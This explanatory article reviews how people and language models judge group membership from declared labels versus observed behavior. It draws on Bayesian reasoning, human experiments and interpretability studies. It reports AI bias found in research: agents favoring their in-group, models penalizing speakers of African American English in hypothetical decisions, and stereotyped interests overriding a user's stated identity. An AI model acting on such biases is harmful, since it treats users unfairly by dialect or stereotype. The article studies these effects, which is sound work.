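# Do Language Models Track Group Membership by Declared Labels or by Observed Behavior?

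## What is a declared label, what is behavioral evidence, and how should they be weighed?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also run as agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and exchanges messages with people or other agents. When several agents share a task or compete in a game, each has to work out who is on its side. It can judge by what the others are called or by what they have done. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied how people choose between these two kinds of evidence, and newer research studies the same question in language models.

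Suppose two teams, Blue and Gold, play a game in which every agent splits ten points between two others each round. A newcomer, A7, tells a Blue agent that it is Blue too, but gives most of its points to Golds over the next three rounds. A7's declared label suggests that it is Blue, while its behavior suggests that it is Gold. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), language-model agents play nearly the same game, and one line in their logs includes the text "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10". The team names in parentheses are labels, and the giving of four points is behavior.

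A declared label is a statement of group membership, whether it comes from the party itself, another party or the prompt (the text a model receives as input). Behavioral evidence is anything an observer has seen a party do or say, apart from statements of membership, such as how it divides points or its style of writing. The distinction is slightly blurry. If a player shouts "you started the fight" at the Golds, the remark counts as behavior because it doesn't state the player's own team, but it reveals the player's side about as plainly as a label would.

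An agent's in-group is the group it belongs to, and any other group is an out-group. If the Blues an agent has watched keep giving to other Blues, that pattern is a group norm. A7's own gifts to Golds are its individual record.

### Which group is it in, and what should one expect of a member?

So far, the question has been whether A7 is in fact Blue. Its label may be a lie or a mistake, and its acts are evidence about that. Suppose instead that the organizer of the game has put A7 on the Blue team, everyone knows it, and nobody can switch. Then A7's three gifts to Golds show that it is a Blue that favors Golds, not that it is a Gold. The remaining questions are how it will behave next and how the other Blues should treat it.

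These questions are easy to confuse because different answers to them can lead to the same conduct. A Blue agent that keeps sharing with A7 may have accepted a false label, which is an error of identification. It may also have judged A7 correctly and stayed loyal anyway, which is a policy, though possibly a bad one. An experimenter who sees only the points cannot tell which happened.

### The label and the acts in odds form

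The question of fact has a standard answer in Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The odds form is the handiest here. Let $B$ stand for "A7 is Blue", $G$ for "A7 is Gold" and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a Blue is than a Gold to produce the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

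To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose A7 is equally likely to be on either team before it speaks, so the odds of Blue are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of Blues and 20% of Golds declare "Blue". If A7 declares "Blue", the label's ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so the odds rise to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 4.75/5.75, or 83%. Each act favors Gold with probability 0.3 if the agent is Blue and 0.7 if it is Gold, so an act that favors Gold has a ratio of 3/7. After one such act, the odds fall to about 2.04 to 1, or 67% Blue. The probability of Blue falls to 47% after a second and 27% after a third.

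With these numbers, the label should outweigh one contrary act and roughly balance two. The rule does not rank either kind of evidence above the other.

The label's value as evidence depends on who else uses it. If 80% of Golds also declare "Blue", the ratio shrinks to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the label alone gives only a 54% probability that A7 is Blue. A single act favoring Gold then lowers that to 34%. Acts can lose their value in the same way, since a Gold infiltrator who shares with Blues for a few rounds brings the 0.3 and the 0.7 closer together. However, the infiltrator loses points by sharing with Blues, but not by declaring a false label.

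Multiplying by 3/7 for every act assumes that the acts are independent once the team is fixed, and often they are not. For example, A7 may have received one instruction, "help the Golds for three rounds", that agents on either team would have followed to the end. The later gifts would then add almost no evidence about A7's team. Suppose that after one gift to a Gold, a Blue gives a second with probability 0.9 and a Gold with probability 0.95. The second gift's ratio is then 0.9/0.95, and the probability that A7 is Blue falls from 67% to 66%, whereas it would have fallen to 47% if the acts were independent. Similarly, an agent that calls itself Blue ten times has supplied little or no more evidence than if it had said so once.

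When A7's membership is certain, the Blue agent instead estimates the chance that A7's *next* act favors Gold. A7's record matters here only because members differ. If every Blue behaved alike, the estimate would stay at 0.3 whatever A7 had done. A common model, a beta distribution over members' habits, treats the group norm as a number of imaginary earlier acts by A7. The more alike the members are, the more acts the norm should count for. If Blues are fairly alike, the norm might count as ten acts, three of them for Gold. Adding A7's three real acts, all for Gold, gives (3 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 46%. If Blues vary widely and the norm counts as only two acts, the estimate is (0.6 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 72%.

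Differences among members also affect the probability that A7 is Blue. A Blue with unusual habits will repeat them, so repeated gifts to Golds are weaker evidence against membership than they would be if all Blues had the same tendencies. Suppose the group norm counts as much as ten observed acts in predicting what a particular Blue will do, and Golds vary in the mirror-image way. After three gifts to Golds, the probability that A7 is Blue is then 36%, instead of 27% without that variation.

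### Finding groups without labels

The odds calculation takes for granted that there are two teams and that everyone knows their names. People often face something harder, a room full of strangers with an unknown number of factions. Models of latent groups, meaning groups that an observer has to infer because nobody announces them, deal with that case. Gershman and Cikara, in *Social Structure Learning*, apply Bayes' rule to whole groupings:

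$$P(\text{grouping}\mid\text{choices})\propto P(\text{choices}\mid\text{grouping})\times P(\text{grouping})$$

The first term on the right is larger for groupings whose members choose alike. On its own, it would tend to split people into many tiny, perfectly uniform groups, so the second term, the prior, favors fewer groups. Gershman and Cikara use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. People enter a restaurant one at a time and sit at tables, which represent groups. Each person is more likely to join a table with more people. With $n$ people seated, $n_k$ of them at table $k$, the next person joins table $k$ with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and opens a new table with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. A larger $\alpha$ makes new groups more likely.

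A toy case with three agents shows how the two terms work in opposite directions. A and B give the same answer on every yes-or-no issue, and C always gives the opposite one. In this example, $\alpha$ is 1 and each group could lean either way on any issue. Before the first issue, the prior probability is 33% that all three agents form one group and only 17% that the correct split holds, with A and B together and C apart. After one issue, the two groupings tie at 27%. The correct split reaches 64% after four issues and 90% after eight, even though no agent has declared a group.

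In these models, an agent's relations with third parties count as evidence about it, whereas a simple tally counts only how often the agent agrees with oneself. *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* (Lau, Gershman and Cikara, 2020) tested whether people also use this evidence. In a brain scanner, 42 participants learned the views of three strangers on eight political issues, then had to side with stranger A or stranger B on an issue they could not see. A and B always disagreed with each other, while C sided with B on five of the eight issues. The more C had agreed with a participant, the more likely the participant was to side with B, even after accounting for B's own agreement with the participant. A tally of agreement with A and B would not predict this effect. The behavioral evidence is rather weak, however. Lau and colleagues call the effect small, and C's agreement made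 no overall difference among the 333 people who did an earlier version of the task, from whom the scanned participants were drawn.

*Inferring the internal structure of groups* (Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2026) provides further evidence that people can make such inferences. Its participants worked out underlying social structures from brief, abstract videos of interactions.

Such a model can also include labels. Gershman and Cikara treat familiar categories as priors, or starting guesses, that observers revise once they see how people treat one another. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, instead treat a visible group cue as a noisy signal. A person's latent group shapes both the cue and the person's preferences, and an observer learns from experience how well the cue predicts the preferences. In the A7 example,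 the observer would have to learn the 20% or the 80% by watching what self-declared Blues go on to do. Across three experiments on whom to copy, Taylor-Davies and colleagues found that people were sensitive to what a group cue meant in its context, and that simpler rules, such as "copy whoever shares my label", did not account for their choices.

### What people do

People can also act on an arbitrary label that carries no other information. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, set up a situation in which participants had no self-interest to serve and no old hostility to act on. In one experiment, as Hornsey (2008) recounts, researchers told participants that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", supposedly based on their guesses at the number of dots on a page. Participants still favored their own group when handing out real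 rewards and penalties. A group defined only by such a label is called a minimal group. Favoritism is the points given to an in-group candidate minus those given to an out-group candidate.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach's theory of prejudice gives labels a smaller role. As Dienstbier summarizes it, racial prejudice results from people expecting members of another race to hold different beliefs. If so, people should show much less prejudice toward a stranger of another race who turns out to share their beliefs, and shared belief can outweigh race. Dienstbier objected that prejudice also leads people to expect disagreement. The theory also had difficulty with marriage, dating and kinship, where people did reject others by race. Mezei, a co-author of Rokeach's, attributed this to perceived social pressure, and found that after adjusting for that pressure, belief mattered more than race in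 those three relationships.

Rokeach's theory concerns how people treat others. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) studied how people first sort others into groups. Earlier experiments had suggested that people automatically register a stranger's race in every setting. Kurzban and colleagues suspected that people are actually tracking alliances, and use race as a cue only where it correlates with alliance.

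Their method relies on memory errors. Participants saw photos of eight men from two rival basketball teams, each paired with a sentence from a heated argument, and then had to recall who had said what. Someone who has mentally sorted the speakers into teams will confuse teammates with each other more often than with opponents. Each team had two Black and two white players, so race did not predict team. When all eight wore the same jersey and only their remarks revealed their team, participants sorted weakly by team (an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) and strongly by race (0.67). When the experimenters changed only the jersey colors to match the teams, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a repeat with new photos, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These effects appeared after less than four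 minutes of exposure.

FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Can race be erased?*, records a preregistered replication of the basic result by Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), *Can race really be erased?*, as successful. The effect also doesn't depend on the jerseys. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that cues about who cooperated with whom were enough to strengthen sorting by coalition and weaken sorting by race, sometimes to nothing.

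The experiments show that people quickly start using a visible marker once it tracks an alliance, and rely less on an older cue that does not. Because the jerseys always agreed with the remarks, the experiments don't show whether people give behavior more weight than labels when the two conflict, as they would for a man in a yellow jersey who argued for the grays.

*Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, by Martinez, Krasner and colleagues, reports a study closer to the case of A7. Participants learned the positions of six people on twelve political issues. Five of the six mostly agreed with one another, and the number of issues on which the sixth disagreed with them varied from none to all twelve. Participants then rated how similar each pair was, and a latent-group model estimated from the ratings how many clusters they had perceived. In one experiment, the instructions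 described all six as registered Democrats, or all six as registered Republicans. The average number of clusters rose from 1.63 with no deviation to 2.14 when the sixth person deviated on half the issues, and to 2.41 at full deviation. In an otherwise matching experiment with no party label, the averages were 1.68, 2.11 and 2.40. The shared label therefore had almost no effect on whether participants grouped the sixth person with the others.

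That is fairly strong evidence that people let an individual's record override a shared label when they judge who belongs together. But Martinez and colleagues assigned the issue positions at random, so the "Democrats" could hold views that few Democrats hold, which would make the label easy to disregard. The participants were also rating similarity, so they could think someone very unlike the other Democrats without doubting that the person was a registered Democrat.

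Splitting off a deviant can also preserve the group norm, because people who treat a non-conforming member as an exception can keep the same expectations of everyone else. Psychologists call this subtyping, and Gordon Allport described it in 1954 as "the device of admitting exceptions". The latent-group account predicts that people become less confident about the remaining members as the deviant grows stranger, then regain confidence once they have set the deviant apart. Martinez and colleagues saw that pattern in the confidence ratings of only two of their seven experiments, so the evidence for this prediction is weaker than the evidence for the splitting itself.

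### Setting the label against the behavior

To find out whether someone goes by labels or by behavior, an experimenter has to pull the two apart. A conflict test does this by having the label point to one group and the behavior to the other. The fullest version crosses them, so that each label appears with each kind of behavior. Here is what a reasoner who applied Bayes' rule exactly would conclude in the A7 example, if every agent declares one team or the other and its acts are independent:

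| Probability that A7 is Blue | No acts seen | One act for Blue | One act for Gold | Three acts for Blue | Three acts for Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares "Blue" | 83% | 92% | 67% | 98% | 27% |
| Declares "Gold" | 6% | 13% | 3% | 44% | under 1% |

A study that varies only the label measures only the first column. There, changing the label moves the reasoner by 77 percentage points, from 6% to 83%, yet three acts are enough to reverse its judgment of a declared Blue. A cruder reasoner that ignores behavior altogether would produce the same first column, so data from that column cannot distinguish the two. A large effect of a bare label, in people or in machines, therefore cannot show that labels outweigh behavior. Tajfel's experiments have this limit by design, as do the earlier minimal-group studies of language models, in which, as Chen points out, the agent never interacts with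 the peers it judges.

Even a proper conflict test can mislead if it uses only one strength of each cue. With one contrary act, the reasoner in the table sides with the label both times (67% and 13%). With three, it abandons the label "Blue" and comes close to abandoning the label "Gold". An experimenter who showed one act would therefore report that labels dominate, while one who showed three would report nearly the opposite about the same reasoner. The label "Gold" takes more contrary behavior to outweigh because only 5% of Blues would use it, against 80% of Golds, a ratio of 16 to 1. A useful conflict test varies the amount of behavior, or at least states how strong each cue ought to be.

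The usual test of Rokeach's theory crossed race with belief and found strong effects of belief. Hyland (1974) argued in *The anticipated belief differences theory of prejudice* that this design cannot falsify the theory. If race still matters after participants learn a stranger's beliefs on a few topics, a defender can answer that race still hints at beliefs on all the others. A declared label can likewise hint at behavior that hasn't been observed. In the last column of the table, A7 has a 27% chance of being Blue if declared Blue and almost none if declared Gold. This gap is correct because three acts are only a sample of what A7 might do. Good inference therefore gives the label some weight even after a conflicting record, and bias would show up as more weight than the label's track record can justify.

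False labels help separate the effect of a label from the effect of behavior. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares runs with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. If wrong labels change the outcome as much as correct ones do, the label itself is probably responsible. If only correct labels change the outcome, the cause is more likely how the labeled agents behave.

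It also has to be clear whether a conflict test measures who counts as a group member or how a known member is treated. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, set explicit labels against described interactions and examined how a language model grouped the parties internally, which bears on membership. Chen paired a stingy member of the agent's own group with a generous outsider and counted the points each received. The labels in Chen's test were true throughout, so it measured only how the agent treated a known member.

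## When a team label and described interactions conflict, which does the model encode?

Berg and colleagues examined a model's internal representations, rather than its outputs, when team labels conflicted with described interactions. Their prompts put Alice and Bob on one team and Carol and Dave on another, then described Alice working closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The representations of the four names grouped by team label in every run. When the researchers removed the labels but kept the interactions, the names grouped by interaction instead. The result is very consistent, but the model is tiny and the measurement is indirect, so the strength of the evidence depends on the details of the method.

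### From hidden states to two groups

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token from the text so far. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 596 million parameters, 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. Berg and colleagues took the hidden states of the four names at layer 14, halfway through the model. They ran each condition with five random seeds, each of which produced a new set of 200 differently worded prompts. The names rotated through the roles, so "Alice" below stands for whoever filled the first role.

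The next step was to estimate the mutual information between each pair of names. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. If Bob's state changes predictably with Alice's from one prompt to the next, the pair has high mutual information.

Four names make six pairs, which fill a symmetric table. Here is an invented one, with rows and columns in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave:

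$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.23&0.20&0.20\\0.23&0&0.20&0.20\\0.20&0.20&0&0.23\\0.20&0.20&0.23&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The table describes a network that links every pair of names, and the method splits it in two while keeping the total weight of the cut links low. Separating Alice and Bob from Carol and Dave cuts four links of 0.20, a total of 0.80. Separating Alice and Carol from Bob and Dave cuts links totaling 0.86. Separating one person from the rest cuts links totaling only 0.63, so the method also penalizes uneven splits.

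The method finds the cut by computing a score for each name. The list of scores is the Fiedler vector (the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from $M$). The Fiedler partition puts names with positive scores on one side and names with negative scores on the other. For the table above, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

Berg and colleagues check a proposed pair of teams by taking the difference between the teams' average scores, which they call the separation. The separation is 1 for Alice and Bob against Carol and Dave, the highest possible value for two pairs, and 0 for Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave.

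A separation near 1 means that the scores line up cleanly with the teams, but the teams may differ only slightly. If the two entries of 0.23 were 0.2001 instead, the separation would still be 1. The within/across ratio measures the size of the effect. It is the average mutual information within teams divided by the average across them, here 0.23/0.20 = 1.15.

### Labels against interactions

Described interactions are enough to produce a grouping when no other cue conflicts with them. One set of prompts used sentences such as "Alice handed the report to Bob" and never mentioned teams. The partition recovered the two implied teams in all five seeds, with a separation of 0.94. When all four people interacted equally, it recovered those teams in none of the five seeds.

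The conflict test compared three kinds of prompt. In the table, "label split" means Alice and Bob against Carol and Dave, and "interaction split" means Alice and Carol against Bob and Dave.

| Prompts | Separation, label split | Separation, interaction split | Ratio, label split | Ratio, interaction split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and interactions agree | 0.94 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Labels and interactions conflict | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
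| Interactions only | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

The partition followed the labels in all five seeds in each of the first two rows, and the interactions in all five seeds in the last row. The ratios are more informative than the separations. When labels were present, the ratio was nearly the same whether the described interactions supported them (1.16) or contradicted them (1.15).

When the text included an announcement that the teams had been rearranged, the partition matched the new teams in all five seeds, with a separation of 0.97 for the new teams and 0.22 for the old ones.

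These results don't show that the model gave labels too much weight, because the team labels and the interactions are compatible. The narrator states who is on which team, and nothing in the story suggests that the narrator is wrong. People often work with members of other teams, so Alice's work with Carol is weak evidence that she has changed teams. A careful human reader would group Alice with Bob if asked about teams, and with Carol if asked who works together. The test measures which of the two facts more strongly affects how the model represents the names.

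### Could the wording explain it?

The comparison favored the labels, which pair off all four people, while the interactions pair only Alice with Carol. Suppose that a shared label and a described collaboration raise mutual information equally, so that the Alice–Carol entry in the invented table also becomes 0.23. The cut still follows the labels, with a separation of 0.99 against 0. A result that almost entirely favors the labels could therefore come from two equally strong cues.

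The ratios count against that explanation. In the invented table, strengthening the Alice–Carol link raises the ratio for the interaction split from 0.93 to 1.00. In the real data, the ratio was 0.98 with or without the collaboration. Describing Alice and Carol as working together seems to have had little effect when labels were present.

This result may come from where the researchers took the measurement. In a model of this type, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. If the label sentence came first, and the researchers read the hidden state at each name's first mention, the interactions came too late to affect it. The measurement would then match the labels regardless of how the model handles the conflict. Berg and colleagues do not say which mention of a name they used or in what order the sentences came. The reassignment result would be evidence against this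 explanation if those prompts restated the old teams before announcing the new ones.

Another worry is that the hidden states of the two names in a sentence like "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob" could vary together just because the names appear side by side, whatever the sentence means. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on how context reshapes a model's representations of words, tested the effect of adjacency. It fed models long sequences of unrelated words, in which only words that were neighbors on a hidden map could follow each other. The words' hidden states came to mirror the map, and later work confirmed this result. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also notes earlier evidence that models use position in the text to keep track of which entities belong together.

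The published ratios contain a hint of such an effect. If team membership were the only thing linking the names, a ratio of 1.16 for the label split would imply about 0.93 for the interaction split. The actual interaction ratio was 0.98, even when labels and interactions agreed and nothing in the story tied Alice to Carol. Some other feature of the text must have linked Alice with Carol or Bob with Dave, perhaps their matching positions in parallel sentences.

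Adjacency alone can't fully explain the split, because prompts that listed all four names as "one unified team" produced no stable split. But those prompts put them all in the same sentence. A better control would pair the names without making them teammates, as in "Alice and Bob have brown hair; Carol and Dave have red hair."

In other experiments, Berg and colleagues trained small neural networks separately, with no communication, so that networks in the same group would give the same answers. The mutual information showed false groups when all the networks received the same input, but none when each received its own random input. The four names in a prompt always share an input, so the researchers could not use separate inputs to rule out false groups in the language model.

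Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model, one layer and templated prompts, and that the effects are modest in absolute terms. The five seeds draw on the same templates, so their agreement shows the result is repeatable, but not that it would hold with different wording. Nobody appears to have rerun the conflict test on a larger model.

### What a model encodes and what it acts on

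Even if the model encodes the label more strongly, it may not act on the label. The conflict prompts never required a decision, so they can't show whether it would. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if an observer can decode it but it does not help cause the response.

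Researchers found that language models often encode a structure from context without being able to use it well. They gave Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the same kind of word sequence as in *ICLR*, and the hidden states again came to mirror the grid behind the sequence. The models then saw examples of a simple rule, such as "move two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the smallest grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% accuracy. A grid of words is very different from a pair of teams, but the result is suggestive because the models used a stated structure much better than one they had to pick up from a sequence, even when they encoded both.

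Stated identities can also have little effect on a model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups such as young Democrats. In one small component of the model, the distances between groups resembled the real differences between their answers in Pew surveys. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt brought the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, when the total error was about 0.37. Copying internal activity from one group's prompt to another's had a clear effect for only one of six combinations of attributes, race with political ideology, which was among the combinations the model mapped least accurately.

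Even when an opponent's past behavior can be decoded from a model's hidden states, it also may not change the model's choice. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave Llama-3-8B histories from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could tell from any layer with perfect accuracy whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting. The model still favored defection on all 100 prompts. The decoding was easy because each opponent had repeated a single move, and defecting against a cooperator isn't necessarily a mistake.

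A probe can also succeed simply because the answer is already in the prompt. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) therefore compares its probe with a classifier that uses only the literal contents of the prompt. Any probe for declared labels needs a similar baseline.

There is better evidence that a model uses such a representation in a larger model that reasons before it answers. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model played against opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's last move. The prompt never named the strategy, so the model could infer it only from the opponent's moves. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which opponent strategy the model represented and which move it favored. For all five opponents,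 the represented strategy tended to change before the favored move did. Against opponents that always made the same move, the representation of the strategy settled less than halfway through the reasoning, while the choice of move settled near the end.

We would expect that ordering if the belief drives the choice, but it isn't proof. The model can also choose well without a correct belief. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but assigned an average probability of 87% to the best move, defecting, because that is also a safe response to uncertainty.

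The most direct way to show that a model uses a representation is to alter it and see whether the output changes. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) used this method to study models' tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". In two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B, and Llama-3 8B, replacing the signals on a small set of internal connections reduced this bias more than altering the same number of random connections. It also damaged the models' general language ability, so those connections do much more than separate in-groups from out-groups. *TrustMI* (2026) takes the same approach to trust, learning changes to a model's internal activity that make an assistant trust its user more or less.

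A comparable experiment on team labels would end each of Berg and colleagues' prompts with a decision, such as whom Alice should ask for help. The researchers would then alter the model's internal representation of the label and see whether the answer changed. The result would depend on where they intervened. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told models of 3 to 12 billion parameters which object was in which box, then told them to swap two boxes' contents. The models mostly left the original pairings in place and worked out the new one when a question required it. If models handle teams the same way, the names' hidden states could encode only the label while the model could still use the interactions. Models can act on observed behavior while labels are in view. When given scripted histories, Chen's agents did what they had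 watched their own group do.

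## Do models treat a stated identity like one shown by how someone writes?

Alice's team existed only in a prompt, but political parties, races and genders appear in training data, from which models have learned something about how their members write. A model can therefore take a user's group from a statement such as "I'm a Republican" or infer it from the user's posts.

### Guessing a party from text

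Models are moderately good at guessing people's political party from what they write. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B the writing of 3,511 Debate.org users who had called themselves Democrats or Republicans. They added about 2,000 Reddit users whose party they inferred from well-received comments in partisan forums. They scored the guesses by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. Each F1 score combines precision (for Republicans, the share of "Republican" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of Republicans the model finds). Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1.

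GPT-4o scored 0.65 when guessing a user's party from a single Debate.org argument, and Llama scored 0.62. On Reddit, GPT-4o scored 0.61 using a user's comments in one non-political forum, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user. On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a user's party almost as well as arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75), while arguments about sports and music were much less useful.

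A model may also encode more about party than its answers show. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the author's party for each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe that Tam trained on the model's hidden states for the same tweets reached an AUC of 0.945 at layer 18 of 32.

AUC and accuracy are on different scales. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic tweet, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy is the share of all tweets that the probe labels correctly, including those with no hint of party. Suppose a third of the tweets contained no such hint, and the probe scored all of those in the middle and separated the rest perfectly. It would misrank only half of the pairs in which both tweets were uninformative, so its AUC would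 be $1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1/3)^2=0.944$. Its accuracy could not exceed $2/3+1/6$, or 83%.

Tam attributes part of the gap to uninformative tweets. In this example they account for the difference between 94.5% and 83%, but not for the further drop to 64.4%. Some of that drop probably comes from training, since the probe learned from labeled tweets while the model answered without examples. The rest would come from information the model encodes but doesn't use when it names a party.

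The model does seem to use the probe's direction when writing about politics. Tam pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model completed sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", the model praised comprehensive coverage when pushed one way and warned of a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed the other. Not every completion moved as expected, but the direction clearly affects the slant of the output. This does not show that the model treats a user differently after reading the user's partisan posts. The direction may represent the slant of a text rather than its author's party.

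### Four ways to signal the same group

The fullest comparison of the two routes concerns race and gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, took thousands of requests for medical, salary and legal advice and signaled the user's group in four ways. An explicit statement is a declared label, while dialect and earlier conversation are behavioral evidence. A name falls somewhere in between. The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess each user's race:

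| Cue | Example | Black users whom Llama identified as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | A memory note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.8% |
| Name | A memory note that the user's name is Tyrone | 4.8% to 11.5% |
| Earlier conversation | A question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | 0.1% to 1.7% |

They then examined the advice itself, from Llama, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each request, they subtracted the answer without any cue from the answer with one, and checked whether different cues shifted the same requests in the same direction. Shifts from names and from explicit statements correlated at 0.84, but shifts from dialect correlated with those from other cues at only 0.49. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue type was the same, compared with 0.66 for a single group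 signaled in different ways. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the advice more than which group it signals.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Names and explicit statements both appear in a memory note, and having a note may shift the answers whatever it contains. Each shift is also measured from the same no-cue answer, so random variation in that answer moves all the shifts together. If no cue had any effect and all the answers were equally noisy, any two sets of shifts would still correlate at 0.5. The researchers averaged the name results over many names but had only one dialect version of each request, so extra noise in the dialect results could explain part of their low correlation.

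Comparing Black and White users directly avoids most of these problems and also shows that the cues are not interchangeable. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made a "yes" more likely for Black users than for White users, and others made it less likely.

One reason is that the model often doesn't identify the group. Llama's guess about race predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. After adjustment for the intended race and the reading level of the text, Llama was about 6 percentage points more likely to advise seeking medical care when it guessed "Black" than when it guessed "White". So the cues may differ partly in how well they let the model identify a user's group, and not only in how the model treats the user once it has. The guesses are imperfect evidence, because the prompt told Llama to fall back on what was most plausible in the US population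 when unsure, which probably favored "White". A model can also encode a group that it fails to name, as Tam's probe shows.

This complicates an earlier finding about dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback did not remove the prejudice, and sometimes widened the gap between the models' overt and covert stereotypes. Tonneau and colleagues also cite Bui and colleagues (2025), who found discrimination against speakers of German dialects, and Sun and colleagues (2025), who argued that alignment training increases implicit bias by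 making models less aware of race.

Hofmann and colleagues interpret their result as covert racism. But if a model rarely identifies dialect speakers as Black, it may be reacting to the dialect itself, or to features that come with it, such as simpler wording. The harm to the speaker is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because hiding a user's stated race from the model wouldn't change how it reacts to dialect.

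### When a user's interests contradict the user's statement

In everyday use, models often see both kinds of evidence. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small models on conversations where the two conflicted. A simulated user stated an identity, such as being a man, then spent six rounds asking about interests stereotypically associated with another group, such as clothing design. A probe estimated which group the model represented the user as belonging to.

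When the user stated no identity, interests alone could lead the probe to classify the user as Asian. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, it did so in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always override it. In Gemma, when users said they were white or non-binary, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74%) than the stated one (24% to 39%). The same happened whenever the interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. In Llama, the probe's predictions mostly matched the stated identity, though it predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

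Berg and colleagues found the reverse with teams, where the labels prevailed. Here the model is plainly making a mistake, because liking miso soup is very weak evidence of someone's race and people rarely misstate their own. Even six such clues should not outweigh the statement. Some of the error may be forgetting rather than stereotyping, since after six rounds of neutral conversation the stated gender remained Gemma's most likely answer in only 69% of cases. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained the probe only on introductions, so it may be less reliable later in a conversation.

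The effect on what users would see was smaller. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly about the user's gender or race. For less direct requests, such as a story or a recommendation, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points in Gemma's answers, but the other two models showed no consistent rise.

### Telling the model who is asking

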